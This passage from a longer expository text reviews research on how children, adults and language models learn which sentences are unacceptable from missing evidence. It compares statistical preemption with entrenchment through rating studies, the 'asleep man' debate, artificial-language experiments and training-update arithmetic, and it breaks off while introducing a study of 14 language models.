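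The more common a verb was overall, the less the adults and the 9- to 10-year-olds liked errors with it. Each unit of log frequency lowered the rating by 0.16 points for adults and 0.13 for the older children. With natural logarithms, adults would rate an error about 0.7 points lower for a verb a hundred times as common. The youngest group showed no such effect. The frequency of the paraphrase made no detectable difference at any age.

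Ambridge and colleagues suggest that many paraphrases are too rare for anyone to learn much from them. By their counts, causatives with "make" account for 0.4% of uses in speech to children, and passives for 2.2%. But a raw count may be the wrong measure of preemption, because Goldberg's condition is about how often speakers choose the paraphrase when the missing form would also suit the situation. A verb can have a low count because such situations seldom arise. The study also had only four verbs for each kind of error, too few to show whether preemption works for some constructions and fails for others.

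The result for the youngest children may reflect the task more than what they know. Blything, Ambridge and Lieven (2014), in *Children Use Statistics and Semantics in the Retreat from Overgeneralization*, suspected that rating sentences is too hard at that age. They studied errors like "unsqueeze" by asking 20 children aged 3–4 and 20 aged 5–6 to finish sentences such as "Lisa squeezed the sponge and then she…" while a cartoon showed the action being reversed. Both groups produced fewer "un-" forms when alternatives like "release" and "loosen" were common, as preemption predicts. The younger group also produced fewer when the verb itself was common, as entrenchment predicts. In an earlier rating study with the same verbs, neither frequency predicted the ratings of 5- to 6-year-olds.

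### Why the two counts are hard to separate

Ambridge and colleagues analysed the two counts separately because the counts tend to rise and fall together (collinearity). The table shows an extreme case with invented verbs, where the rating is for an error like "Daddy giggled the baby".

| Verb | All uses | Causatives with "make" | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| blick | 100 | 5 | 3.5 |
| dorp | 1,000 | 50 | 2.5 |
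| fleem | 10,000 | 500 | 1.5 |

The rating falls by one point whenever the total count or the causative count grows tenfold. The first pattern looks like entrenchment and the second like preemption. Since causatives are 5% of the uses of every verb, the two explanations fit equally well, and so does any mixture of them. Asking more people to rate the same three verbs would not distinguish between them.

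A verb that breaks the pattern would help. Suppose "gank" has 1,000 uses but only 5 causatives. Entrenchment predicts a rating of 2.5 and preemption predicts 3.5. If people gave it 3.0, both might be affecting the rating, but so might some peculiarity of the verb's meaning. With only one such verb, there would be no way to tell.

Real verbs are less extreme, but the correlation between the counts was 0.7 in one earlier study and 0.9 in another. When two predictors have a correlation of *r*, the variance of each estimated effect grows by a factor of

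$$\frac{1}{1-r^2}$$

compared with uncorrelated predictors. The factor is about 2 for a correlation of 0.7 and about 5 for 0.9. In the second case researchers would need roughly five times as many verbs to get equally precise estimates, and English may not have enough suitable verbs.

Separate analyses avoid this problem but create another, because a count with no effect of its own can still predict ratings if it is correlated with one that has an effect. In the 2015 study the paraphrase count did not predict ratings, so it is unlikely to have produced the apparent effect of total frequency. When both counts predict ratings, separate analyses cannot show which one matters. Bidgood, Ambridge and colleagues (2014), in *The Retreat from Locative Overgeneralisation Errors*, found that people tolerated errors like "Lisa filled water into the cup" most with newly taught verbs, less with rare verbs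 and least with common ones. They noted that this could support either account and didn't try to decide between them.

By 2018, five papers had reached seemingly contradictory conclusions about preemption and entrenchment. In *Effects of Both Preemption and Entrenchment in the Retreat from Verb Overgeneralization*, Ambridge, Barak and colleagues (2018) reanalysed earlier data, ran an extended replication and combined the results in a meta-analysis. They replaced raw frequencies with measures based on the chi-square statistic, which compares how often a verb occurs in a construction with how often it would by chance. For errors in sentence patterns, preemption and entrenchment each almost always predicted the ratings when tested alone, but the two were so closely correlated that the analysis could rarely separate their effects. For "un-" errors, where the two counts have no sentences in common,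 both effects appeared independently. The meta-analysis also found both effects, and preemption appeared to grow stronger with age.

The absence of a preemption effect in 2015 is therefore weak evidence against preemption, since studies with better measures usually find one. The independent effects are more convincing, but they were found with a prefix on single words, so it remains uncertain whether both processes also operate separately on whole sentences.

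### Expected and observed counts

Anatol Stefanowitsch, a linguist, proposed in 2008 that learners compare how often a verb occurs in a construction with how often it should. Boyd and Goldberg (2011), in *Learning What NOT to Say*, describe his calculation for "Dad said Sue something nice", which English speakers reject. In his corpus of 136,551 verb uses, "say" occurs 3,333 times and the double-object construction 1,824 times. If verbs and constructions combined at random, the expected number of double objects with "say" would be

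$$\frac{1{,}824 \times 3{,}333}{136{,}551} \approx 44.5$$

The actual number is zero. The formula for independent occasions gives this a probability of about 10⁻¹⁹ if the assumed rate, *p*, is the construction's 1.3% share of all verb uses.

This method gives the learner an expected rate, but the rate ignores meaning. The method therefore predicts that "sleep" or "rain" should have appeared in the double-object construction by now, although there is little anyone could mean by using them that way. Boyd and Goldberg object that the method would rule out too much. "Snore" and "pray" are common verbs that almost never take an object, yet people accept "He's snoring his head off" and "She prayed her way through" a difficult time.

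The method is also uninformative about rare verbs. If a verb occurred 50 times in Stefanowitsch's corpus, the expected number of double objects would be 0.7, and the probability of finding none would be about one half. The blog post *indirect negative evidence* (2016) quotes the linguist Charles Yang, who argues that this is normal in language. Under Zipf's law, a few words account for much of what people say, while most words are rare and most combinations of words are rarer still. A child will therefore never hear a huge number of acceptable combinations.

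Preemption can explain why "snoring his head off" is acceptable. "He snored" doesn't mean the same thing, so speakers who say it are not avoiding the longer sentence. In 2015 Clarice Robenalt and Adele Goldberg tested this idea by comparing sentences with and without an obvious competing paraphrase. "The magician disappeared the rabbit" competes with "made the rabbit disappear". People preferred the version with the rarer verb "vanish", as both accounts predict. "Make" plus "disappear" is also about ten times as frequent as "make" plus "vanish" in a large American corpus that Boyd and Goldberg searched. "The lifeguard swam the children to shore" has no obvious competitor, and people found "swam" about as acceptable as the much rarer "backstroked".

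Entrenchment predicts that "swam" will sound worse in this sentence, because people have heard "swim" so often without an object. Robenalt and Goldberg's result therefore favours preemption. But it depends on finding no difference, like the null result for preemption in 2015, and on a decision about which sentences have a competitor. Meaning may also contribute, since a lifeguard who swims children to shore physically moves them, which suits the transitive.

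### "The asleep man"

The longest dispute about preemption concerns adjectives. English speakers say "the man is asleep" but avoid "the asleep man", and they treat "afraid", "afloat" and "alive" in much the same way. Neither meaning nor sound explains this, because speakers accept "the sleeping man" and "the scared child", which have similar meanings, and "the astute comment" and "the aloof woman", which have similar sounds. The restricted words, which linguists call a-adjectives, consist of "a-" and a recognizable stem with a related meaning, such as "sleep" or "float". Many began as prepositional phrases ("asleep" comes from Old English "on sleep"), but few speakers know that.

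Boyd and Goldberg used a game to study how people learn the restriction. Adults saw two animals of the same kind on a screen, each with a label, and one moved to a star. They then answered a question such as "Which cow moved to the star?" If the cow's label was "asleep", they could say "the asleep cow" or "the cow that's asleep". The labels included real a-adjectives, real adjectives with similar meanings, invented words that looked like a-adjectives ("ablim", "adax") and other invented words ("chammy", "flitzy").

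About twenty people took part in each of three experiments, which differed only in what the experimenter said during an opening demonstration. In the first, the demonstration contained none of the words that participants would later use. In the second, it included two of the four invented a-adjectives, three times each, in sentences like "The pig that was ablim moved to the star". In the third, those two words appeared in sentences like "The hamster that's ablim and proud of himself moved to the star". The table gives the percentage of answers with the adjective before the noun.

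| Label | Experiment 1: no a-adjectives | Experiment 2: "that was ablim" | Experiment 3: "ablim and proud of himself" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real, like "asleep" | 20 | 14 | 31 |
| Real, like "sleepy" | 78 | 90 | 94 |
| Invented, like "ablim" | 62 | 24 | 89 |
| Invented, like "chammy" | 88 | 94 | 99 |

In the first experiment, people were somewhat reluctant to put "ablim" before a noun, so they must have extended the restriction on "asleep" to similar words. In the second, six examples made participants far more reluctant. They avoided "the ablim pig" almost as much as "the asleep cow". They also tended to avoid this position for the two invented a-adjectives that the experimenter had not used, putting them before the noun 28% of the time, against 20% for those the experimenter had used. According to Boyd and Goldberg, participants reasoned that the experimenter could have said "the ablim pig"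 and chose not to.

In the third experiment the experimenter had another reason for using the longer sentence, because nobody says "the proud of himself hamster". As in the earlier point about sampling assumptions, a choice is informative only if the speaker was free to choose otherwise, so a learner who takes this into account should draw no conclusion about "ablim". Indeed, people no longer avoided placing it before the noun. A learner who only counted uses should have behaved the same way in the second and third experiments, since each of the two demonstrated words followed the noun three times in both. Boyd and Goldberg therefore see the contrast as evidence for preemption over entrenchment.

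To answer the worry that children can't reason this way, Boyd and Goldberg cite a 2002 experiment with 14-month-olds. The infants watched an adult switch on a light with her head. A week later, most of those who had seen her do it with her hands free copied her, while most of those who had seen her holding a blanket around herself used their hands. Infants can thus discount an action that has another explanation, but doing this with the grammar of a sentence is a further step.

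### Yang's reply

In his 2015 reply, *Negative Knowledge from Positive Evidence*, Yang argued that children hear too few relevant sentences for preemption to work. He searched about 180,000 utterances addressed to children and found only 65, or about 0.04%, in which an adjective appeared in a relative clause, as in "anything that is sharp". These were spread over 46 different adjectives.

Eighteen of these adjectives never appeared before a noun in the same corpus, so a learner relying on preemption might conclude that they cannot. This would be wrong for twelve of them, including "careful", "jolly" and "annoying". Nine of the twelve a-adjectives in Yang's sample never appeared in a relative clause, so the learner would have no evidence against using them before a noun. In a larger corpus of 4.3 million words that Yang examined, eight of the wrongly excluded adjectives still never preceded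 a noun, and eight a-adjectives still never appeared in a relative clause.

The wrong exclusions are not a fair test of preemption, because most of these adjectives had appeared in a relative clause only once, and a single paraphrase is weak evidence, as Boyd and Goldberg say. Yang also counted only relative clauses, although he mentions "the sleeping cat" as another possible competitor of "the asleep cat". The a-adjectives that never appeared in a relative clause are a more serious problem, because there is no evidence to weigh.

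Yang also points out that preemption should work in the other direction. "Green" occurs thousands of times in speech to children, and he says it always comes before the noun when it modifies one. The smaller corpus contains about 8,500 adjectives before nouns and 65 in relative clauses. At that ratio, a learner who hears "green" before a noun a thousand times should also hear it in seven or eight relative clauses, and a learner who heard none might reject "the one that is green". To avoid this mistake, the learner would have to know that relative clauses accept almost any adjective.

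Yang also had other explanations for the experiments. Hearing a construction makes people more likely to use it (priming), so the relative clauses in the second experiment may have led people to produce more of them. This seems unlikely to account for the result, because the demonstration in the first experiment contained just as many relative clauses, and the answers with "chammy" in the second experiment did not shift towards them. He is more persuasive about the third experiment. Adults usually join words of the same kind with "and", so people may have inferred from "ablim and proud" that "ablim" is an ordinary adjective like "proud". If they had only ignored uninformative sentences, the figure for "ablim" should have returned to about 62%, but it rose to 89%. However, answers with the adjective before the noun became more common for every kind of word in that experiment, so the rise for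 "ablim" may partly reflect that general shift.

### Learning the restriction from what children do hear

Yang proposes that a-adjectives resemble words and phrases that English speakers already don't put before nouns. People don't say "the here delivery" or "the behind the fence dog". These words and phrases can follow adverbs like "right" and "straight", as in "right here" and "straight out of the house", and a-adjectives take similar adverbs, as in "wide awake", "fast asleep" and "go right ahead". Ordinary adjectives rarely do ("right nice" is odd in most dialects). A child who noticed the resemblance could treat "asleep" like "here" and would have no reason to say "the asleep man".

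In the corpus of 4.3 million words, "right here" and "right there" occurred over 3,000 times. Eight of the twelve a-adjectives occurred with an adverb of this kind at least once, whereas none of the 15 adjectives that merely sound similar, such as "amazing" and "available", did so. The child must still decide whether the other four a-adjectives belong with the eight. Yang answers this with the Tolerance Principle, which he had proposed in 2005. A rule that could apply to *N* items remains productive, meaning that learners extend it to new cases, only if the number of exceptions *Nₑ* satisfies

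$$N_e \le \frac{N}{\ln N}$$

For *N* = 100, the natural logarithm is about 4.6, so the rule tolerates at most 21 exceptions. French adjectives usually follow the noun, but Yang found 20 that precede it in speech to children. Those 20 would be within the limit if there were 80 others. He had found at least 120 others halfway through the corpus, so a French child can safely treat the usual order as the rule.

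For a class of *N* items, the permitted share of exceptions is 1/ln *N*, which falls from 40% for 12 items to 22% for 100 and 14% for 1,000. Yang derives the formula from the processing time that exceptions add. Experiments suggest that speakers take longer to process regular words when the rule has exceptions. With too many exceptions, a general rule no longer saves time, and the learner does better to store each word separately.

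For the twelve a-adjectives, the rule can tolerate 12/ln 12, or about 4.8, exceptions. It would therefore still hold even if all four words without adverbs were exceptions, and all twelve words would behave like "here", including the ban on preceding a noun. The learner does not need to estimate how often "the asleep man" should have occurred.

The principle can also produce negative knowledge when a rule fails. Suppose a child knows 100 verbs that might take the double-object construction. If the child has heard at least 79 of them in it, the remaining 21 are within the limit and the child will extend the construction to them. If the child has heard only 50, the rule is not productive, so the child memorizes those 50 and has no basis for extending the construction to an unheard verb such as "donate". "John donated the museum the painting" is unacceptable because nothing in the child's grammar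 produces it.

This approach avoids estimating how often a missing sentence should have occurred, but it still uses gaps in the data. A verb the child has not yet heard in the construction counts as an exception, and the approach considers only the number of exceptions, regardless of how often each verb could have appeared there. The outcome can therefore depend on how much the child has heard so far, since a verb may be missing only because it is rare.

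### The answer from Goldberg and Boyd

In *A-adjectives, statistical preemption, and the evidence*, Goldberg and Boyd (2015) disputed that adverbs such as "right" and "well" show a-adjectives to be a special class. They searched 450 million words of American English for a-adjectives after "right", "well", "far" and "straight". "Well aware" occurred 1,591 times, but the other combinations were very rare ("right afraid" occurred nine times), and "asleep" and "afloat" never occurred with these adverbs. Ordinary adjectives often did, as in "far better" and "far greater". The search did not include "wide" or "fast", so it missed "wide awake" and "fast asleep", but those look more like fixed phrases than evidence that a-adjectives resemble "here", since nobody says "fast here".

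They also objected to Yang's list of twelve. Five of the words, "across", "around", "away", "apart" and "ahead", are usually considered locative particles, like "here" and "out", rather than adjectives. All five are among the eight that Yang found with adverbs. Without them, only three of the remaining seven words ("awake", "aware" and "asleep") appear with adverbs, and the other four exceed the formula's limit of 7/ln 7, or about 3.6. Yang had noted that a simple majority vote would give the same answer as his formula, but that test also fails with three words out of seven.

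Another difficulty is that some locative particles precede nouns, as in "the outside world" and "the down payment", so a child could not learn to avoid "the asleep man" just by classing "asleep" with them. The child must also have learned somehow which particles can't precede nouns. Yang could reply that children never form a rule placing words like "here" before nouns, and so have nothing to unlearn. But then a child must notice that "asleep" is not an ordinary adjective before applying the rule for ordinary adjectives to it.

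The two sides also disagree about when children learn the restriction. Yang examined about 2,300 uses of a-adjectives by children whose average age was just under three, and found none before a noun. He concluded that children know the restriction very early. That conclusion is itself an inference from absence, and it depends on how often children who did not know the restriction would say something like "the afraid dog". Goldberg and Boyd cite later evidence that children are not aware of the restriction until about age ten.

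If so, children can learn by preemption from much more speech. Yang's larger corpus represents about a year of what some children hear. Ten times as much speech would contain about 6,000 adjectives in relative clauses, at the rate in his smaller corpus. Goldberg and Boyd agree that the relevant sentences are sparse and argue that this is why learning takes so long. The late age fits their account better than Yang's, though it does not show that children use preemption. Yang's criticism still matters for restrictions that children master early.

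### The limits of correlation

In all the rating studies, the restriction itself affects the counts, a problem that better statistics cannot solve. People say "she made him laugh" partly because they reject "she laughed him". The more firmly speakers reject the transitive, the more often they will need the paraphrase, so it would be more common with the verbs that sound worst in the transitive, even if speakers had learned the restriction from the verb's meaning.

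People know common verbs better and may rate sentences containing them more confidently, which would make low ratings even lower without any inference from a missing construction. If so, acceptable sentences with common verbs should also get higher ratings. The 2015 analysis left out acceptable sentences because neither hypothesis made a prediction about them, so it could not test this explanation.

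Even if a count affects learning, it may not show how the learning works. Ambridge and colleagues suggest that constructions compete whenever a speaker wants to express a meaning, and that each use of a verb in one construction strengthens it relative to the others. Hearing "the baby laughed" would then weaken "Mom laughed the baby", and hearing "made the baby laugh" would weaken it more because the meaning is closer. Both effects would appear in the ratings even though the speaker never noticed that anything was missing.

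To separate these possibilities, researchers have to control the learner's input. They can teach people an invented language in which one kind of evidence varies while the other stays fixed, or remove chosen sentences from the text used to train a language model.

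## Experiments in which the missing data are controlled

In an invented language, the experimenter decides which sentences never occur and whether a missing sentence has a competitor with the same meaning. Participants are new to the language, so the experimenter knows exactly how often they have heard each word. Using an invented language also removes the circularity in the rating studies, because participants have no reason to reject anything in it until the experimenter leaves something out.

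### Separating preemption from entrenchment

Samara, Wonnacott and Ambridge, in *Statistical learning of restricted generalizations in an artificial language*, taught 80 English-speaking adults an artificial language. Each sentence consisted of a verb and one of two particles, "gos" or "kem", and came with a short animation. "Chila" (bounce) occurred only with "gos", "tombat" (roll) only with "kem", and "coomo" (drop) with both. Two groups of participants heard the same 192 sentences, but the particles meant different things in each group.

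| Sentence | Times heard | Meaning in the entrenchment group | Meaning in the preemption group |
|---|---|---|---|
| chila gos | 64 | he bounced the ball | he bounced the ball |
| tombat kem | 64 | the ball rolled | he made the ball roll |
| coomo gos | 32 | he dropped the ball | he dropped the ball |
| coomo kem | 32 | the ball dropped | he made the ball drop |
| chila kem | 0 | the ball bounced | he made the ball bounce |

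Neither group ever heard "chila kem". In the preemption group, it would have meant nearly the same as "chila gos", so whenever the group heard "chila gos", Freddie could have said "chila kem" instead. In the entrenchment group, the two sentences described different events, so hearing "chila gos" 64 times showed only that the verb was common and never appeared with "kem".

The participants then listened to Freddie's friend Ellie, who sometimes said silly things, and rated her sentences on a five-point scale. Some of her sentences contained "panjol" (spin), a verb that had not appeared in training. The important comparison is between "chila kem" and "panjol kem". The participants had heard neither before, but they had heard "chila" often and "panjol" never, so only the absence of "chila kem" was conspicuous.

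The preemption group rated "chila kem" about 0.65 points lower than "panjol kem", while the entrenchment group did not rate it lower at all. Samara and colleagues report Bayes factors, which compare how probable the ratings are if there is an effect with how probable they are if there isn't. The factor was 139 in the preemption group, which is strong evidence for an effect. In the entrenchment group it was 0.09, so the ratings were about eleven times as probable if there was no effect. Participants who produced sentences themselves showed a similar pattern.

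Comparing two unheard sentences keeps a preference for familiar sentences from affecting the result. The entrenchment group gave the "gos" and "kem" sentences they had heard ratings about 0.4 points higher than unheard sentences with the same verbs. This difference gives entrenchment some apparent support, but people often prefer what is familiar, and they could do so without concluding that the unfamiliar sentence is wrong.

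The entrenchment group had also learned what the particles meant, which the comparison requires. Its members chose the right particle for the scene about 95% of the time, with both "coomo" and the new verb.

The researchers planned four more experiments. The first was an exact replication, and the second doubled the training to 384 sentences over two days. The third was for five- and six-year-olds, who learned nouns because verb patterns are difficult to teach to children. The nouns came from animal noises, so a mouse was a "squeako". In the entrenchment version, one particle marked a single animal and the other marked a crowd. The fourth taught adults the same language the children learned.

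*Learners restrict their linguistic generalizations using preemption but not entrenchment* reports five studies with adults and children. All five found a preemption effect. Three found evidence against an entrenchment effect, and the other two were inconclusive about entrenchment. The paper concludes that forms compete only when they have the same or similar meanings.

### What the learners had occasion to hear

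A learner who counts the occasions on which a missing form could have been used should behave as these participants did. "Coomo" occurred with each particle half the time. If "chila" worked the same way in the preemption group, the probability of hearing "gos" on all 64 occasions would be 1 in 2⁶⁴, or about 5 × 10⁻²⁰. The entrenchment group had no such occasions, because the animations for "chila" always showed somebody bouncing the ball. "Chila kem" would have been false every time, so it would have been absent whether or not the language allowed it.

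An attentive participant in the entrenchment group might notice that the animations showed balls dropping by themselves but never bouncing by themselves. Freddie therefore had no chance to describe a ball bouncing by itself. So the experiments are good evidence against one version of entrenchment, in which any use of a verb counts against all its missing uses. They do not test a version in which a common verb's absence from a construction is informative because the verb has probably had many chances to appear there.

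The choice of baseline may also hide a small effect. If people like familiar verbs, that preference should raise their ratings of "chila kem" relative to "panjol kem", which could cancel out a weak entrenchment effect. There are signs of such a preference in the first study. The estimated difference between the groups was one point, but only 0.65 of it came from the preemption group's lower ratings of "chila kem", so the entrenchment group must have rated "chila kem" about a third of a point higher than "panjol kem". Comparing a common restricted verb with a rare one would have been a fairer test of entrenchment, because participants would know both verbs.

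Another complication is that feedback during training may explain some of the difference between the groups. In half the blocks participants copied Freddie's sentences, and in the other half they tried to finish a sentence before learning how Freddie would have said it. Someone in the preemption group who typed "chila kem" would then have seen and heard "chila gos". This is a mild form of direct negative evidence, like the reformulations parents give. Someone in the entrenchment group who made the same mistake would have received the same answer, but could have thought they had chosen the wrong meaning. However, participants copied sentences before they first had to complete any, so they may not have made many mistakes.

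### Back to real verbs

The results are hard to reconcile with the 2015 ratings of English verbs, in which Ambridge and colleagues found an effect of overall frequency but no effect of the paraphrase's frequency. A later study, *The crosslinguistic acquisition of sentence structure*, collected ratings from adults and two age groups of children in English, Japanese, Hindi, Hebrew and K'iche', a Mayan language. Frequency predicted the ratings at every age in all the languages except K'iche', where the corpus was small and the study found only sporadic effects of preemption. In the other four languages, the study could not distinguish preemption from entrenchment because the two counts were too closely correlated.

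If only competing forms matter, the effect of overall frequency in English needs another explanation. One possibility is that overall frequency reflects competitors that researchers failed to count. Speakers can describe making somebody laugh in many ways, including "cracked him up" and "had him in stitches", which a search for "make" plus "laugh" misses. People who often talk about laughing probably also often talk about causing it. The verb's total frequency could then be a better guide than a count of one paraphrase to how often speakers chose another form over the transitive.

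The same reasoning might explain the errors with "un-", for which Ambridge, Barak and colleagues (2018) found separate effects of preemption and entrenchment. The researchers counted competitors like "release" and "loosen", but speakers can also say "let go" or just describe what happened next, and they have more occasion to do so with actions they often talk about. Part of the apparent entrenchment effect may therefore be preemption by forms the researchers didn't count.

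Entrenchment may also be real but slow. Adults have heard "laugh" for many years in varied conversations, whereas the participants encountered "chila" 64 times, or perhaps 128 with the longer training. Doubling such a small amount of exposure is a weak test of what decades might do. The experiments show that preemption can work quickly on its own, but not that it fully explains the ratings of real verbs.

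### How the rest of the language matters

The evidence about a missing sentence has so far come from uses of the same verb, but learners can also take other verbs into account. In 2008 Elizabeth Wonnacott, Elissa Newport and Michael Tanenhaus taught adults an artificial language with two constructions that meant exactly the same thing. Perek and Goldberg (2017) report in *Linguistic generalization on the basis of function* that when each of the twelve verbs appeared in only one construction, participants tended to keep it there. When some of the verbs appeared in both, participants were more willing to use the others in both.

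To see why this is reasonable, suppose that a learner has heard a verb four times, always in construction A. The verb may be restricted to A, or it may alternate and have occurred in A each time by chance. If alternating verbs use each construction half the time, an alternating verb has a 1 in 16 chance of occurring in A all four times. Suppose also that half of all restricted verbs occur only in A. A learner who thinks that a tenth of verbs alternate should then conclude that there is about a 1% chance that this one does. For a learner who thinks that nine tenths of verbs alternate, the chance is about 53%. The same absence of construction B therefore gives the first learner good reason to avoid using it, but not the second.

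Seeing a verb more often in only one construction can convince a learner that it doesn't alternate, even in a language where most verbs do. After eight uses, all in construction A, the second learner's 53% would fall to about 7%. Wonnacott (2017) reports the same pattern in the 2008 participants, who were less likely to extend a verb to the other construction if they had often encountered it in one. This does not favour entrenchment over preemption, because the constructions were synonymous, so whenever the verb appeared in one, the other could have been used instead.

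It is less clear that children learn from the whole language in this way. According to Perek and Goldberg, a similar study in 2011 replicated the basic findings with children. But when Wonnacott later compared adults with six-year-olds, only the adults generalized more after hearing some nouns alternate. A child who judges each word separately would need more examples of a rare word before rejecting a combination, because common words would not help.

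### Constructions with different meanings

Two constructions in a natural language seldom mean exactly the same thing, so a learner may have a good reason to use a verb in a construction where it has never occurred. Perek and Goldberg studied this with two word orders that do not exist in English, using the ending "-po" to mark the animal being acted on. "The rabbit the cat-po mooped" meant that the rabbit strongly affected the cat, for example by sending it flying off the screen. "The panda-po the pig pilked" meant that the pig affected the panda only weakly.

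English speakers show how strong an effect is by choosing a different verb, such as "smack" instead of "tap", and not by changing the word order. Participants therefore could not have brought the idea that word order marks strength from English. Earlier experiments were open to the objection that participants relied on expectations from English, because they used distinctions that English speakers do not expect individual verbs to control.

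The first experiment involved 24 students over two sessions. One group heard three verbs in one word order, always describing strong effects, and three verbs in the other order, always describing weak effects. The second group heard two of the six verbs in both orders. At the test, both groups used verbs in whichever order suited the scene, even if they had never heard the verb that way, and they rated such sentences as acceptable. Like the entrenchment group that learned from Freddie, they had seen no scenes that called for the missing combinations, so they had little reason to think those combinations were wrong.

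In the second experiment, a new group of participants heard one of the six verbs in the same word order for both strong and weak effects. Half the scenes with this verb therefore fitted the other word order, but the speaker never used it. Participants were much more reluctant to change the word order for this verb, and also more reluctant to do so for the other five, although they had no direct evidence about those. With new verbs, they still chose the word order that fitted the meaning.

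Perek and Goldberg attribute this to statistical preemption. Participants could have taken the one verb that did not alternate as a sign that each verb in this language has its own pattern of use, and become more cautious about using any verb in a new construction. This would be the same kind of inference as in the 2008 study, where verbs that alternated had made people more willing to use other verbs in new constructions.

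But participants might also have relied on whichever cue was more reliable. In the second experiment the verb predicted the word order every time, while the strength of the effect predicted it in only eleven cases out of twelve. A learner who followed the more reliable cue would also stick to the familiar order for all six verbs, and would have to use meaning for a new verb because no other cue was available. Such a learner need not have noticed that the speaker passed up a better sentence. In the first experiment people generalized even though both cues were perfect, so reliability cannot fully explain why they went beyond what they heard. It might still explain why they were cautious in the second.

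### Absences outside language

If learners draw on a general ability to reason about missing data, they should also show it with things other than sentences. *When Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* describes how, when something has not happened, people must decide whether it could still happen or never will. Its two experiments varied how surprising an absence was and asked people to judge the patterns in what they saw.

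The participants distinguished coincidences from significant patterns, and their judgments were consistent with a simple Bayesian model. These results support the idea that people weigh an absence by how unlikely it was, at least when a task leads them to look for patterns.

People also have to consider how the examples were selected. In *Selective sampling and inductive inference*, Hayes, Banner and colleagues (2019) tested whether they do by showing everyone the same examples and changing only the story about where they came from. In the first of four experiments, 100 students imagined they were scientists on an unexplored island, trying to find out which animals had "plaxium blood". The students opened 20 boxes, each containing a small bird with plaxium blood.

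Half the students learned that the expedition had sampled only small birds because time and money were short (category sampling). The others learned that the sample contained only animals that had passed a screening test for plaxium blood (property sampling). All the students then judged whether a sparrow, a pigeon, an owl, an ostrich, a mouse and a lizard also had plaxium blood. These animals are listed from most to least similar to the small birds, as rated by other people in a pilot study.

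As with the edible mushrooms, the absence of other animals is informative only when the sample is drawn from everything that has the property. An expedition that collects only small birds will find no lizards with the property, even if many have it. In all four experiments, people who believed the animals were sampled by property extended the property less widely than those who believed they were sampled by category.

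The first experiment also tested how this kind of inference interacts with direct negative evidence. Half the students in each group saw five more animals (a crow, a seagull, an eagle, a squirrel and a frog) that did not have plaxium blood. The model predicts that these examples make the most difference under category sampling, because under property sampling the absence of other animals already provides much the same information. As predicted, the negative examples changed how much the sampling story mattered.

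The other experiments varied the number of animals in the sample and how common each category was, and both changed the effect of the sampling story in line with the model. A run of two small birds might be luck, and so might a run of twenty on an island where nearly every animal is a small bird. People who had only a vague suspicion of screened samples would have no reason to respond to these details.

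Hayes and colleagues therefore provide good evidence that people can adjust for filtering in the right direction, but it is harder to say whether they adjust enough. The right amount depends on what each person believed about island animals beforehand, and sensible people might disagree about whether an ostrich has the same blood as a sparrow.

The task also made the adjustment unusually easy. The instructions explained the filter before anyone opened a box, and each filter let through every suitable animal and nothing else. The same model could in principle handle filters that let through some of the unsuitable cases, but Hayes and colleagues considered only filters that excluded them all. Boyd and Goldberg's participants did something harder when they discounted "ablim and proud of himself", because nobody told them that the rest of the phrase explained the word order.

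In everyday life, data are usually filtered without any explanation. Hayes and colleagues give the example of a personnel manager who studies the records of current employees to learn what makes people succeed. The files leave out every applicant who was turned down. If the company has only ever hired graduates, the records cannot show how well other people would have done, but the manager sees a long list of successful graduates and no sign that anyone is missing. The students on the island might have made the same mistake if the instructions had not told them who was missing.

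### When people overlook what is missing

People may also fail to use an absence when no filter is involved. The feature-positive effect is the tendency to give more weight to something present than to something absent. Cherubini (2013), in *Missing the dog that failed to bark*, considers how it would affect medical diagnosis. Bulging eyes are a familiar sign of Graves' disease (also called Basedow's disease), which is one kind of thyroid disease. If a patient with a thyroid disorder has normal eyes, a doctor should therefore be more inclined to suspect another kind. A doctor who gives too little weight to absent signs will be less confident of that diagnosis than the evidence warrants.

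People are sometimes right to give more weight to the presence of a sign than to its absence. Suppose that half the patients with Graves' disease have bulging eyes and nobody with another thyroid disorder does. Seeing bulging eyes would settle the diagnosis, while not seeing them would only halve the odds of Graves' disease.

A proper test needs a sign whose presence and absence are equally informative. If 80% of patients with one disease and 20% of those with another have a rash, its presence multiplies the odds on the first disease by four, and its absence multiplies the odds on the second by four. Someone who finds the rash more persuasive than its absence is making an error. Cherubini remarks that direct evidence that people rate present clues as more important had been lacking, despite theoretical interest in this bias. The extent of the error is therefore less certain than the many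 anecdotes about overlooked clues might suggest.

People's success in the other experiments doesn't rule out the idea that they may have trouble thinking of what is missing. Freddie had only two particles, so anybody who kept hearing "chila gos" would almost certainly think of "chila kem". The island study asked about a pigeon and a lizard by name. In both, the experimenter supplied the missing possibility, and the participants only had to judge what its absence meant. A doctor seeing a patient with normal eyes has to think of bulging eyes before learning anything from their absence.

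## What language models learn from missing text

In the experiments with people, somebody usually had to mention the missing possibility before anyone could judge what its absence meant. A language model in training does not need this help, because it learns by predicting the next word of a text. Before it receives that word, it assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary, including those that never appear.

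### How a failed prediction counts

After each prediction, training adjusts the model so that the actual word would have been more probable. The probabilities have to add up to one, so the other words lose some. A model computes its probabilities from a score for each word, and the standard training rule pushes the score of word *w* by

$$\Delta z_w = \eta\,(y_w - p_w)$$

Here *p* is the probability the model gave the word, *y* is 1 for the word that came next and 0 for all others, and η is a small step size. Suppose that after "The baby laughed" a model gives "her" a probability of 5% and "trombone" 0.01%, and the sentence ends there. The push against "her" is 500 times as strong as the one against "trombone". As in the Bayesian calculation, an absence counts for more when the missing item was more expected. The push weakens as the probability falls, so the probability of a word that never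 comes keeps falling but never reaches zero.

Training changes weights that many predictions share, so it cannot change one score at a time. Training on a sentence with "laugh", for example, also affects what the model predicts for "giggle". Because these side effects can raise or lower a probability, the rule alone doesn't determine whether training on "She made him laugh" makes "She laughed him" more or less probable.

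The rule suggests why preemption might be hard for such a learner. "The baby laughed" teaches a model that "laughed" can end a sentence without an object. "She made him laugh" teaches much the same, but under preemption it should also be evidence against "She laughed him", which the speaker could have said instead. To learn this, the model would need to know, when it has read only "She", that the speaker is about to describe somebody causing laughter. A child may be watching it happen, but the model has only the earlier text, which often doesn't indicate what the speaker is about to describe.

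### Fourteen models and 120 verbs

In *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?*, Dongxin Guo, Jikun Wu and Siu Ming Yiu looked for preemption in 14 existing models, from GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to LLaMA-2 with 70 billion. They used 120 combinations of a verb and a construction. Eighty involved choices like the one between "donated the books to the library" and "donated the library the books", and the rest involved causatives such as "laugh" and verbs such as "pour" and "fill".

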